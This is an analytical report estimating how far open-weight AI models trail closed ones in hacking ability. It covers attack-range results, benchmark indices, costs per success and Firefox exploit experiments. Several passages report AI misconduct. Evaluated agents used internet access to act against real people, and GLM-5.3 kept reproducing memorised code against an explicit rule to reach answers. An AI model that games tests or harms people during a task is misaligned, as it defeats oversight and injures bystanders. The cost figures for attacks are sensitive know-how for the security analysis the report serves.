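| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
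| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

The range prices are costs per attempt, and AISI reported no completed attack by any of these four models. If GLM-5.2 failed in all ten runs, its true success rate is probably below 26%, so a completed attack would probably cost at least about $180 on average, and these runs can't set an upper limit. The same calculation gives a minimum below $5 for V4-Pro, but that figure is nearly meaningless because the model stopped even earlier.

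The short-task prices look more like costs per success, because both models in each pair solved the tasks every time. AISI doesn't specify whether "per task" means one attempt or all five. If it means all five, each success cost a fifth of the listed price. But including only tasks that both models always solved selects the easy ones. The two pairs may also have solved different tasks, so GLM-5.2's $6.12 and V4-Pro's $0.28 aren't directly comparable.

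Which model is cheaper per success on hard tasks depends on how quickly each model's success rate falls as tasks get harder. Assuming the ratio of prices per attempt is the same on hard tasks as on easy ones, GLM-5.2 is cheaper per success than Opus 4.6 only if it succeeds at least 40% as often. It could fall short of that on many individual tasks, even though the two models have similar average success rates. V4-Pro would still be cheaper per success than Opus 4.5 if it succeeded only 2.3% as often.

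Failed attempts may also cost more than successful ones, because a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the token limit. The prices are therefore good evidence that open-weight models can do simple hacking tasks cheaply, but poor evidence about the difficult tasks for which someone would most want a frontier model.

These figures all use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and cautions that real costs may differ. An attacker who wants to avoid the developer's monitoring would probably also use another provider and pay that provider's price.

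### Kimi K3 finishes once in ten runs

Within days, AISI and CAISI released the first official results for a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights, and updated it on August 12.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3's runs ended at step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven of their ten runs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the leaders on AISI's July chart.

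The assessment gives no lag in months for the range, but earlier results make it possible to work one out. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 was next, with an average of 16. The lag then depends on what counts as catching up:

| Standard on "The Last Ones" | Leading closed model | Open-weight match | Lag to the release of the weights |
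|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 steps on average | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| At least one completed attack in ten runs | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Just under 4 months |
| 22 steps on average | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None by July 2026 | At least 4 months |

The lag is shortest for the most alarming standard, a completed attack, but that result rests on a single success. A model with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% could plausibly succeed once in ten runs, so a completed attack could cost anywhere from twice to 400 times as much as a run. Still, leaving out the completed attacks, Kimi K3 averaged about 15 steps per run, compared with about 18 for Mythos Preview.

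The gap was wider on exploits. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with partial credit for progress toward a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

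The most serious outcome on ExploitBench, and the one an attacker would care about most, is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like on the target. The leading US models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's score of 32%, more than two-fifths of the leading models' average score, therefore came entirely from lesser results. Zero successes in 41 tries doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can't achieve code execution, since a model with a success rate as high as 7% would sometimes get the same result.

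AISI and CAISI turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the public couldn't have got the same results from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July, someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would have turned away was therefore choosing between Kimi K3, which finished the range once in ten runs, and stronger models that would have blocked much of the work.

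### From the range to a real network

AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. A real attacker would first have to get that access, for example by stealing a password, and the range does not include this stage.

"The Last Ones" is also easier than many real networks because its designers built in a route to the database, nobody watches the network or responds to the attack, and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI said in April that it couldn't be sure whether even Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

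These differences make real attacks less likely to succeed than attacks on the range, but the lag may not change, because open-weight and closed models both benefit from the missing defenders. It would change only if defenses hurt one kind of model more than the other. They would plausibly hurt open-weight models more, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on short tasks, and avoiding detection requires even more careful planning. With so few ranges, this is only a reasonable guess.

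Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models or the software around them, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. A criminal group could spend weeks tuning both. It could also have a person step in when the model gets stuck, or allow more tokens than the tests' limit of 100 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

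A model can also fail a range and complete it soon afterward. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes later tests in which Mythos Preview completed both ranges AISI gave it.

### Harder ranges in December

During one of AISI's hacking tests, AI agents used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, an incident AISI disclosed in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them by October 1, with tighter control over internet access. The tighter control makes the tests safer but a little less realistic, because AISI had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have.

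By then AISI also needed harder ranges, since the best closed models were finishing "The Last Ones" in most runs. On December 1 it published results for Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol, which led the July chart, never did. AISI again turned off the models' safeguards against hacking.

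Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. No defenders were watching, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so the true difficulty is somewhat uncertain. Even so, if an open-weight model matches this result at a similar cost, a person with a few hundred dollars will be able to afford the attack from the day the weights come out. For this kind of task, low-resource actors may be able to afford to use an unguarded equivalent almost as soon as one appears.

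A week later, on December 8, AISI updated its estimate of the lag in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is about four months to the hosted version and five to the weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July, although open-weight models have become much more capable.

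This is some evidence against the guess that better defenses would leave open-weight models further behind. The lag on these harder ranges was, if anything, shorter than the nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones". But neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, which is how AISI had described Zero Energy the week before. The lag behind the Astra models had therefore only begun.

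In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports three successful breaches in ten runs and a cost of about $42, described in one place as "a run" and in another as "per successful run". If every run costs $42 and three in ten succeed, a breach costs $140 on average rather than $42. With only ten runs, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about $65 to $630.

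## Indices that turn many cyber tests into one lag

AISI compared models on its own tests and counted the months between models with matching results. CAISI and Epoch AI combine results from many tests into one hacking score per model, then find when the best closed models had that score. They put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about four months behind and GLM-5.3 about six to seven, close to AISI's 4 to 7 months. But their figures depend on choices that can each change the estimated lag by months.

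### From test results to an ability score

Average scores are hard to compare across tests, because 40% on a hard test may be better than 80% on an easy one. CAISI solves this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, and the difference between the two determines how likely the model is to succeed.

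CAISI puts both on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1.) As a formula:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))**

A model with an ability of 1,200 succeeds half the time on a task with a difficulty of 1,200. Its odds of success are 10 to 1 (91%) on a task with a difficulty of 800, and 1 to 10 (9%) on a task with a difficulty of 1,600.

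Because neither the models' abilities nor the tasks' difficulties are known in advance, a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best fit the table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability estimate. The table can have gaps, so models that took different tests can still be placed on one scale.

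The scale also shows why a lag in ability doesn't translate into a fixed difference in cost. Suppose one model is 400 points weaker than another:

| Stronger model's success rate | Weaker model's success rate | Attempts the weaker model needs for each one by the stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9 |

If the weaker model costs a fifth as much per attempt, it is cheaper per success on the easy task and more expensive on the other two.

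The method assumes that hacking is one ability, so a model that is better on one kind of task should be better on all of them. Real results fit this only roughly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench (the set of 41 Chrome flaws) and CTF-Archive (difficult "capture the flag" puzzles from a university training site).

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
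|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly level on exploits but 22 percentage points apart on the puzzles. A single score for each model shows a gap somewhere in between. GLM-5.2 is last on both benchmarks, so it ranks last among these four however the benchmarks are weighted, but how far behind it appears depends on how much each one counts.

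### From an ability score to months

A tester can turn a score into a lag by matching releases, as AISI does. The other common way is to draw a line through the leading closed models' scores over time and find when it passed the open-weight model's score.

When the lag is measured against a trend line, it depends on how fast the closed models are improving, so it can shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same. An open-weight model that is 200 points below the line on its release day is four months behind if the closed models gain 50 points a month, but only two months behind if they gain 100.

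When an open model is matched to a closed release, the lag depends on which release is chosen. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores show this, though they come from its general index, which covers much more than hacking. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). It came out about eight months after GPT-5, which it slightly outscored, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't quite match. Linear interpolation between the two closed models gives a lag of just under seven months.

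The scores are also uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. If a tester counts two models as matched whenever the data can't clearly separate them, the lag will be much shorter.

### What the indices found

Here are the main published lags outside AISI's own tests:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
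|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, May 2026 | Average of leading models since January | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, human time on hacking tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI's general scale, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI's hacking scale, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just over 4 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

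The lag on Epoch AI's general index went from three months to four, which is too small a change to count as a trend. Epoch AI put the gap at around 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 in May 2026, but a gap in points from one edition isn't comparable with a gap from another, because new test results can change old models' scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, was 4 to 6 points below GPT-5 in the October scores, depending on the GPT-5 setting, and less than 3 points below it in May.

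CAISI's hacking scale uses results from ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on this scale, so CAISI measures its lag from Opus 4.6's release on February 5 to June 16. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be true because Opus 4.6 was no longer close to those models by June.

Lyptus Research measures hacking ability in human time. Its approach resembles METR's "time horizon", the length, in hours of human work, of tasks that a model completes half the time. A task's difficulty therefore depends on how long it takes people, not on which models solved it. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, so a lag of 5.7 months puts it level with the closed models of late August 2025.

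A time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. A comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* cites METR's results for a Kimi K2 model from November 2025. The model could do 58-minute tasks half the time, but only 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate. The comment rates this as equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier. That lag is double the one in Epoch AI's general index, but METR's tasks are mostly general software work, so it is weak evidence about hacking.

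The highest figure in the table, 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, and it is unclear what date the months are counted back from. Counting from August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, leads to about the time of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 5. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, an Epoch AI newsletter, say the model matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting from October leads to late March or April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

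The convention is to count the months from release. If Barry followed it, Epoch AI and CAISI disagree, because CAISI had already matched the older and weaker GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. If Barry counted from October, the lag at release was only about four or five months, and GLM-5.3 was close to the models that had alarmed AISI in the spring. Anthropic's tests also suggest that it was close to them, at least at building exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares its ability to build them to that of Mythos Preview.

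### A lag grows until the next release

A lag is usually measured on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest, and it grows until a better open-weight model is released. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking, to the closed model Opus 4.6. By that match, GLM-5.2 was just over four months behind on June 16, 2026. By July 26, it was still the best open-weight model for hacking, and the lag had grown to more than five and a half months.

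Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the next day, and CAISI found the model better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests with AISI. Such a release shortens the lag only if the new model matches a more recent closed model than earlier open models did. Otherwise the lag keeps growing by a day every day.

In the second half of 2026, the average lag was perhaps two to five weeks longer than the lag on release day, because a stronger open-weight hacking model arrived about every one to two months. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed in early November. If open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, this difference could grow without limit.

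Closed models that no open-weight model has matched cause a bigger problem, because only their minimum lag is known. For Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the minimum was three months in July, but the final lag could have been four months or fourteen. Leaving such models out makes the average lag too short, because the models that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing.

GLM-5.3 may have caught up with Mythos Preview on this test. CAISI's published score for GLM-5.3 is equivalent to about 61%, above Mythos Preview's 57%, but CAISI took the best of three tries on each flaw. In a separate test with a single try, GLM-5.3 scored 52%. If Mythos Preview's score isn't also a best of three, GLM-5.3 is ahead on its best-of-three score but slightly behind on its single-try score.

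*The Epoch Brief* of November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general index. Three weeks earlier, the closed models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had been close to the top with 166. A new closed release doesn't change the lag already measured for an existing open-weight model, but nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match the new release.

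### Task mix and comparators

Some of the disagreement comes from which tasks a test includes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. The model scores 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beats both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trails both on ExploitBench, so only that benchmark shows a lag behind them, and the length of that lag is unknown.

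This is probably partly because Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The skill may well be real, but an index with many flaw-finding tasks will make such a model look closer to the frontier than an index made up of long intrusions would.

Irregular's tests of long intrusions give a larger gap. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of the multi-stage attack scenarios but completed none of them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers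 say* (2026).

Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. From then to August is a lag of about eight months. This figure is rough because three scenarios completed "at least once" could mean three successes in many attempts.

Even when the tests are the same, the measured lag depends on which model is used for comparison. Irregular put GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out between December 11 and February 19. Depending on which of the three is used, GLM-5.2 was from just under four months to six months behind. That spread covers most of the range in AISI's headline figure.

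The December match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 has the same weakness. AISI points out that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

Developers also have closed models that nobody outside the company can test. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than their Chinese competitors but take months to release them. The Chinese developers can use those months to keep improving. If a US developer holds a model back for three months and an open-weight developer releases immediately, a five-month lag between release dates is an eight-month lag in development.

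To judge how long safeguards hold, it makes sense to measure the lag from release, because the public can't misuse a model before gaining access to it. The development lag is more useful for predicting how long open-weight developers will take to build something comparable.

### Budgets, and a score that rose fourteenfold

Equal token budgets can also allow different amounts of work. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per CTF-Archive puzzle. Tokens the model writes count in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including anything reread, counts at another 2%. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 100,000 are new, would use only 243,000 of its budget. CAISI's limit is therefore less strict than it looks next to AISI's limits, which are in ordinary tokens.

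A limit in dollars would change the comparison again. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes October tests of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench by Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency. GLM-5.3 used the most tokens of the three to reach the lowest of five levels of exploit, 11.3 million on average, but this cost an estimated $3.70, against $7.26 for Opus 4.8. A token limit would therefore handicap GLM-5.3, while a dollar limit, which an attacker with little money faces, would favor it.

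The institute's test is also the clearest public example of how much the set-up matters. In the first round, GLM-5.3 scored an average of 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the run records, on 32 of the 41 flaws GLM-5.3 never called the tool that grades exploits, so it may have written working code that was never scored.

The testers changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the task. Two concerned whether the model's earlier reasoning stays available to it, and the third stated explicitly that the model should use its reasoning mode. They then tested both GLM models again:

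| Model | First score (of 16) | Score with new settings | Flaws where it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 looked worse than a June model from the same developer with the first settings, but it beat Opus 4.8 with the second. The institute made the three changes together, so it couldn't tell which one caused the difference.

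Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 was about 8.7, so 8.34 is probably close to what the model can do in a single try. Without Z.ai's score for comparison, a tester might have accepted a less obvious error. Such mistakes are more likely with open-weight models, because testers often run the models themselves and may know their quirks less well. These mistakes make a lag look longer than it is. To guard against them, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published results before testing GLM-5.2.

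On October 2 the institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. This was a fair description of GLM-5.2, but it was already out of date because GLM-5.3 had come out in August. The institute published the new results four weeks later.

The 41 attempts with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw. Seven of the eight top-level results were arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 never achieved in July. Dividing the total cost by those seven successes gives $97 per success, with a plausible range of roughly $50 to $230. Someone with $300 could try about 18 of these flaws and expect about three successes.

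But they would not yet have a working attack. The flaws were already known, and the test ran Chrome's JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections. An attacker would still have to get past those protections and find people who hadn't updated Chrome.

### Answers from memory

Settings and budgets affect how well a test draws out a model's skill. A more basic objection is that a model may pass without using the skill at all. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Irregular then used an AI agent to help review transcripts of successful runs. In roughly 80% of the reviewed transcripts, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer.

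A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing where the test version differs. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. But remembering the code doesn't help a model find the flaws that attackers would most like to find. Those have been in the code all along, so the remembered version contains them too.

In some runs the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached, so the 80% doesn't mean that four-fifths of the successes were fake. It is unknown how many runs would have failed without the code. The figure also comes from a single bug-finding test, not from the attack scenarios or the benchmarks in CAISI's index.

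That test had no rule against using memory. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by telling a model not to reproduce code from memory.

Memory would skew the lag if it helped open-weight models more than closed ones. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models. If memory helps every model equally, all the scores are too high, but an open-weight model still matches the same closed one, so the lag in months would be about right.

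If one model recalls more of the test answers from memory than another, the measured lag could be too short or too long. Suppose that, by skill alone, an older closed model finds 50 of 100 planted flaws and a newer open-weight model finds 40. If the open-weight model also recalls a quarter of the 60 it would otherwise miss, it scores 55 and appears to have caught up. If only the closed model has this help, it scores 62 or 63, and the open-weight model looks further behind than it is.

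Memorization is more likely to make the lag look too short than too long. A lag always compares a newer open-weight model with an older closed one, and the newer model's training data usually runs later, so it can include more public code, fixes and accounts of known flaws, including flaws that appear in benchmarks. However, the largest closed models may memorize more, which would have the opposite effect.

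CAISI's software tests give a little evidence on whether GLM-5.2 gained more from public material than the other models did, because one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is public and another, CAISI's own PortBench, is private. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and five times as high on PortBench. For Mythos Preview, the ratio rose from 2.8 to 5.6. We would expect both increases if GLM-5.2 had gained more from public material. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks. The benchmarks also test different skills, so PortBench may just suit GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview better.

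## Epoch AI's thousand-dollar Firefox exploits

Most of the browser exploits in those benchmarks targeted a single component without its surrounding protections. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested a more realistic attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 broke into six successive versions of the full Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing per version. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

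### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. Firefox has one because its source code is public, so a fix appears there before the version that includes it is ready. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements. But anyone who works out what a change is for learns of a flaw that is still in users' browsers. The danger continues after the release because not everyone updates at once.

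Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an N-day, and one the developer doesn't know about a zero-day. Exploiting N-days used to be slow work for specialists. In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. At that speed, a patch gap of two or three weeks was fairly safe.

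### Six versions of Firefox

GLM-5.3 received one Firefox version at a time, a few simple tools, and the information public on the day of that version's release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that the version didn't include yet, but gave it no more help, so it had to work out which changes concerned security and which were worth pursuing. An attack succeeded if just opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer, which could include saved passwords or login cookies. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

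The six versions were all those released between September 17 and October 26. Memorization can't explain much of this result, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, probably before most of the relevant fixes existed.

The fixes alone weren't enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered in every attempt, Cornelißen reports. Several of the six successes relied on this flaw, so the six are less independent than they look. The $1,000 price also partly reflects the flaw's presence. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is unknown whether GLM-5.3 can still succeed and what that would cost.

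No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's own. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, which an attacker could easily do too, and otherwise acted just as a real attacker would. They used paid hosting, so an attacker wouldn't have needed the expensive hardware that large open-weight models run on.

### A thousand dollars or a hundred thousand

The $1,000 is what it cost to attack one more version once everything was in place. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 in model fees, including preliminary tests and the experiments needed to build a realistic offline environment. In the cost formula, the first figure is *c*/*p* and the second is roughly *S*, the set-up cost. If an attacker needed all of it, the cost per version would depend mainly on how many versions they attacked:

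| Versions attacked | Set-up cost per version | Repeat cost per version | Total per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| 6 | About $16,700 | $1,000 | About $17,700 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

(The $100,000 is a total, so it probably includes the six attacks themselves. Subtracting them lowers these figures by about 6% at most.)

The last row is hard to reach with Firefox alone. At one release a week, a hundred versions would take almost two years, and the set-up would probably be obsolete by then. An attacker could reach it sooner by also using the set-up on other programs, if it works on them.

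An attacker probably wouldn't need to spend $100,000, though. The researchers had to find out whether the attack was possible, and they had to recreate what was public on past release dates to make the test fair. A criminal now knows that the attack can work, and can stop experimenting after finding one method that works on the current version.

However, the figure covers only model fees and leaves out other costs an attacker would have. It excludes labor, and the full report lists six authors. A real attacker would also have to bring people to the web page and avoid detection.

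Shared tools could matter more than any of this. If twenty attackers split a $100,000 set-up, each pays $5,000, and each attacker's first exploit costs $6,000 instead of $101,000. If someone gives the tools away, it costs $1,000. Such tools already exist. In November Google found an AI framework designed to analyze security fixes and generate exploits from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). That doesn't establish how well the framework works compared with Epoch AI's set-up.

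### Which attacker this represents

Ament and colleagues designed their set-up to resemble that of "an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources". That fairly describes the simple tools, public information and almost no guidance that GLM-5.3 was given, but not the people who built the environment. The experiment therefore best represents someone who has about $1,000 to spend and has obtained a working set-up from somebody else.

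The person from the opening question, with a few hundred dollars, still can't quite afford a Firefox exploit. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the average rate in Epoch AI's price study, it would reach $300 in a little under six months. This assumes that Firefox gets no harder to attack, which is already doubtful given the fix in version 159.0.

It is less clear whether RAND's category of one security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 could carry out these attacks. With a ready-made set-up, such a person could attack about ten versions. Otherwise, they would have to build one for $9,000 or less, under a tenth of what the researchers spent. That seems possible for someone who knows the field and skips most of the experiments, but nobody has tested it.

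The full $101,000 is about twice the $50,000 upper limit of Zhang's second money tier. It would be odd to call a group that could pay that much low-resource, although it could still lack expertise.

### The failure against Chrome

The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. By the same rule as before, a run of failures puts the likely minimum cost of a success at about a third of the money spent, which would be $33,000 if all of it had gone on complete, independent attempts. Some presumably went on preparation, so the true minimum is lower. Chrome was still clearly a much more expensive target than Firefox for GLM-5.3 that autumn, and probably out of reach for anyone with only a few thousand dollars.

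This isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models. Ament and colleagues point out that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed, and they name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then due in early November, as a candidate. The results also aren't strong evidence of which browser is better built, because the attacks on recent Firefox versions depended on one unpublished flaw. Without it, the Firefox results might have been more like the Chrome ones.

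### Anthropic's N-day study

Four months earlier, Anthropic had studied a similar question in its own closed models. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave six models 18 Firefox security fixes from early 2026, one at a time. The models first had to trigger the flaw behind each fix, which shows they understood it, and then turn it into a working exploit, with three tries at each stage. Anthropic had turned off its public models' safeguards for the test.

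| Model | Flaws triggered (of 18) | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | 1 |

The other two models built no exploits. Mythos Preview built its first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, although these times count only the fastest successful try for each flaw. The researchers also gave the three best models 50 tries at triggering each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while the other two models each did so on only one.

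The study also covered 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which Microsoft publishes no source code. A full exploit let someone with a limited account take complete control of the machine. Mythos Preview built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the public models built any, though Opus 4.8 came close several times. If the $15,700 covers all 63 tries, anyone Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview could have bought at least a one-in-eight chance of a full exploit for about $250.

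Microsoft's ratings poorly predicted what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws, and the model triggered 13 of those. It built a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

It is tempting to set the two studies side by side and read off a lag. Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3's weights in late August, between four and five months later. But the tests are too different for that:

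| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine alone | The full browser |
| Starting point | One known security fix | All public changes, with the model choosing |
| Limit | 3 million tokens per try at each stage | 48 hours per attempt |
| Result | 8 exploits from 18 fixes (Mythos Preview) | 6 of 6 versions (GLM-5.3) |
| Cost per success | About $2,000, on Windows only | About $1,000 |

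In Epoch AI's task, the model had to get past all of the browser's protections and find the useful fixes itself, which made the task harder than Anthropic's. But the model could pick whichever fix looked most promising and needed only one attack per version, so its six out of six is not a better result than Anthropic's eight out of 18. Anthropic's 18 fixes came from two Firefox releases, and a model that could exploit one fixed bug from each would have had a perfect score by Epoch AI's count.

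This also makes the difference between Mythos Preview and the public models less reassuring than it looks in the table. An attacker who wants to get into a particular version of a browser may need only one exploit, not eight, and Opus 4.6 had produced one, at least against the engine alone. In an earlier test, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs with Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, again at about $2,000 each, which worked only in the test environment.

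To calculate a lag, someone would have to run GLM-5.3 and a series of older closed models on the same task with the same budget. Epoch AI's six versions would be a better choice than Anthropic's 18 fixes, because the older models can't have seen the fixes for those versions in training. Anthropic's fixes had been public for months when GLM-5.3 came out. Outsiders would need Anthropic's help either way, since the closed models would have to run without their safeguards.

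### Weekly updates

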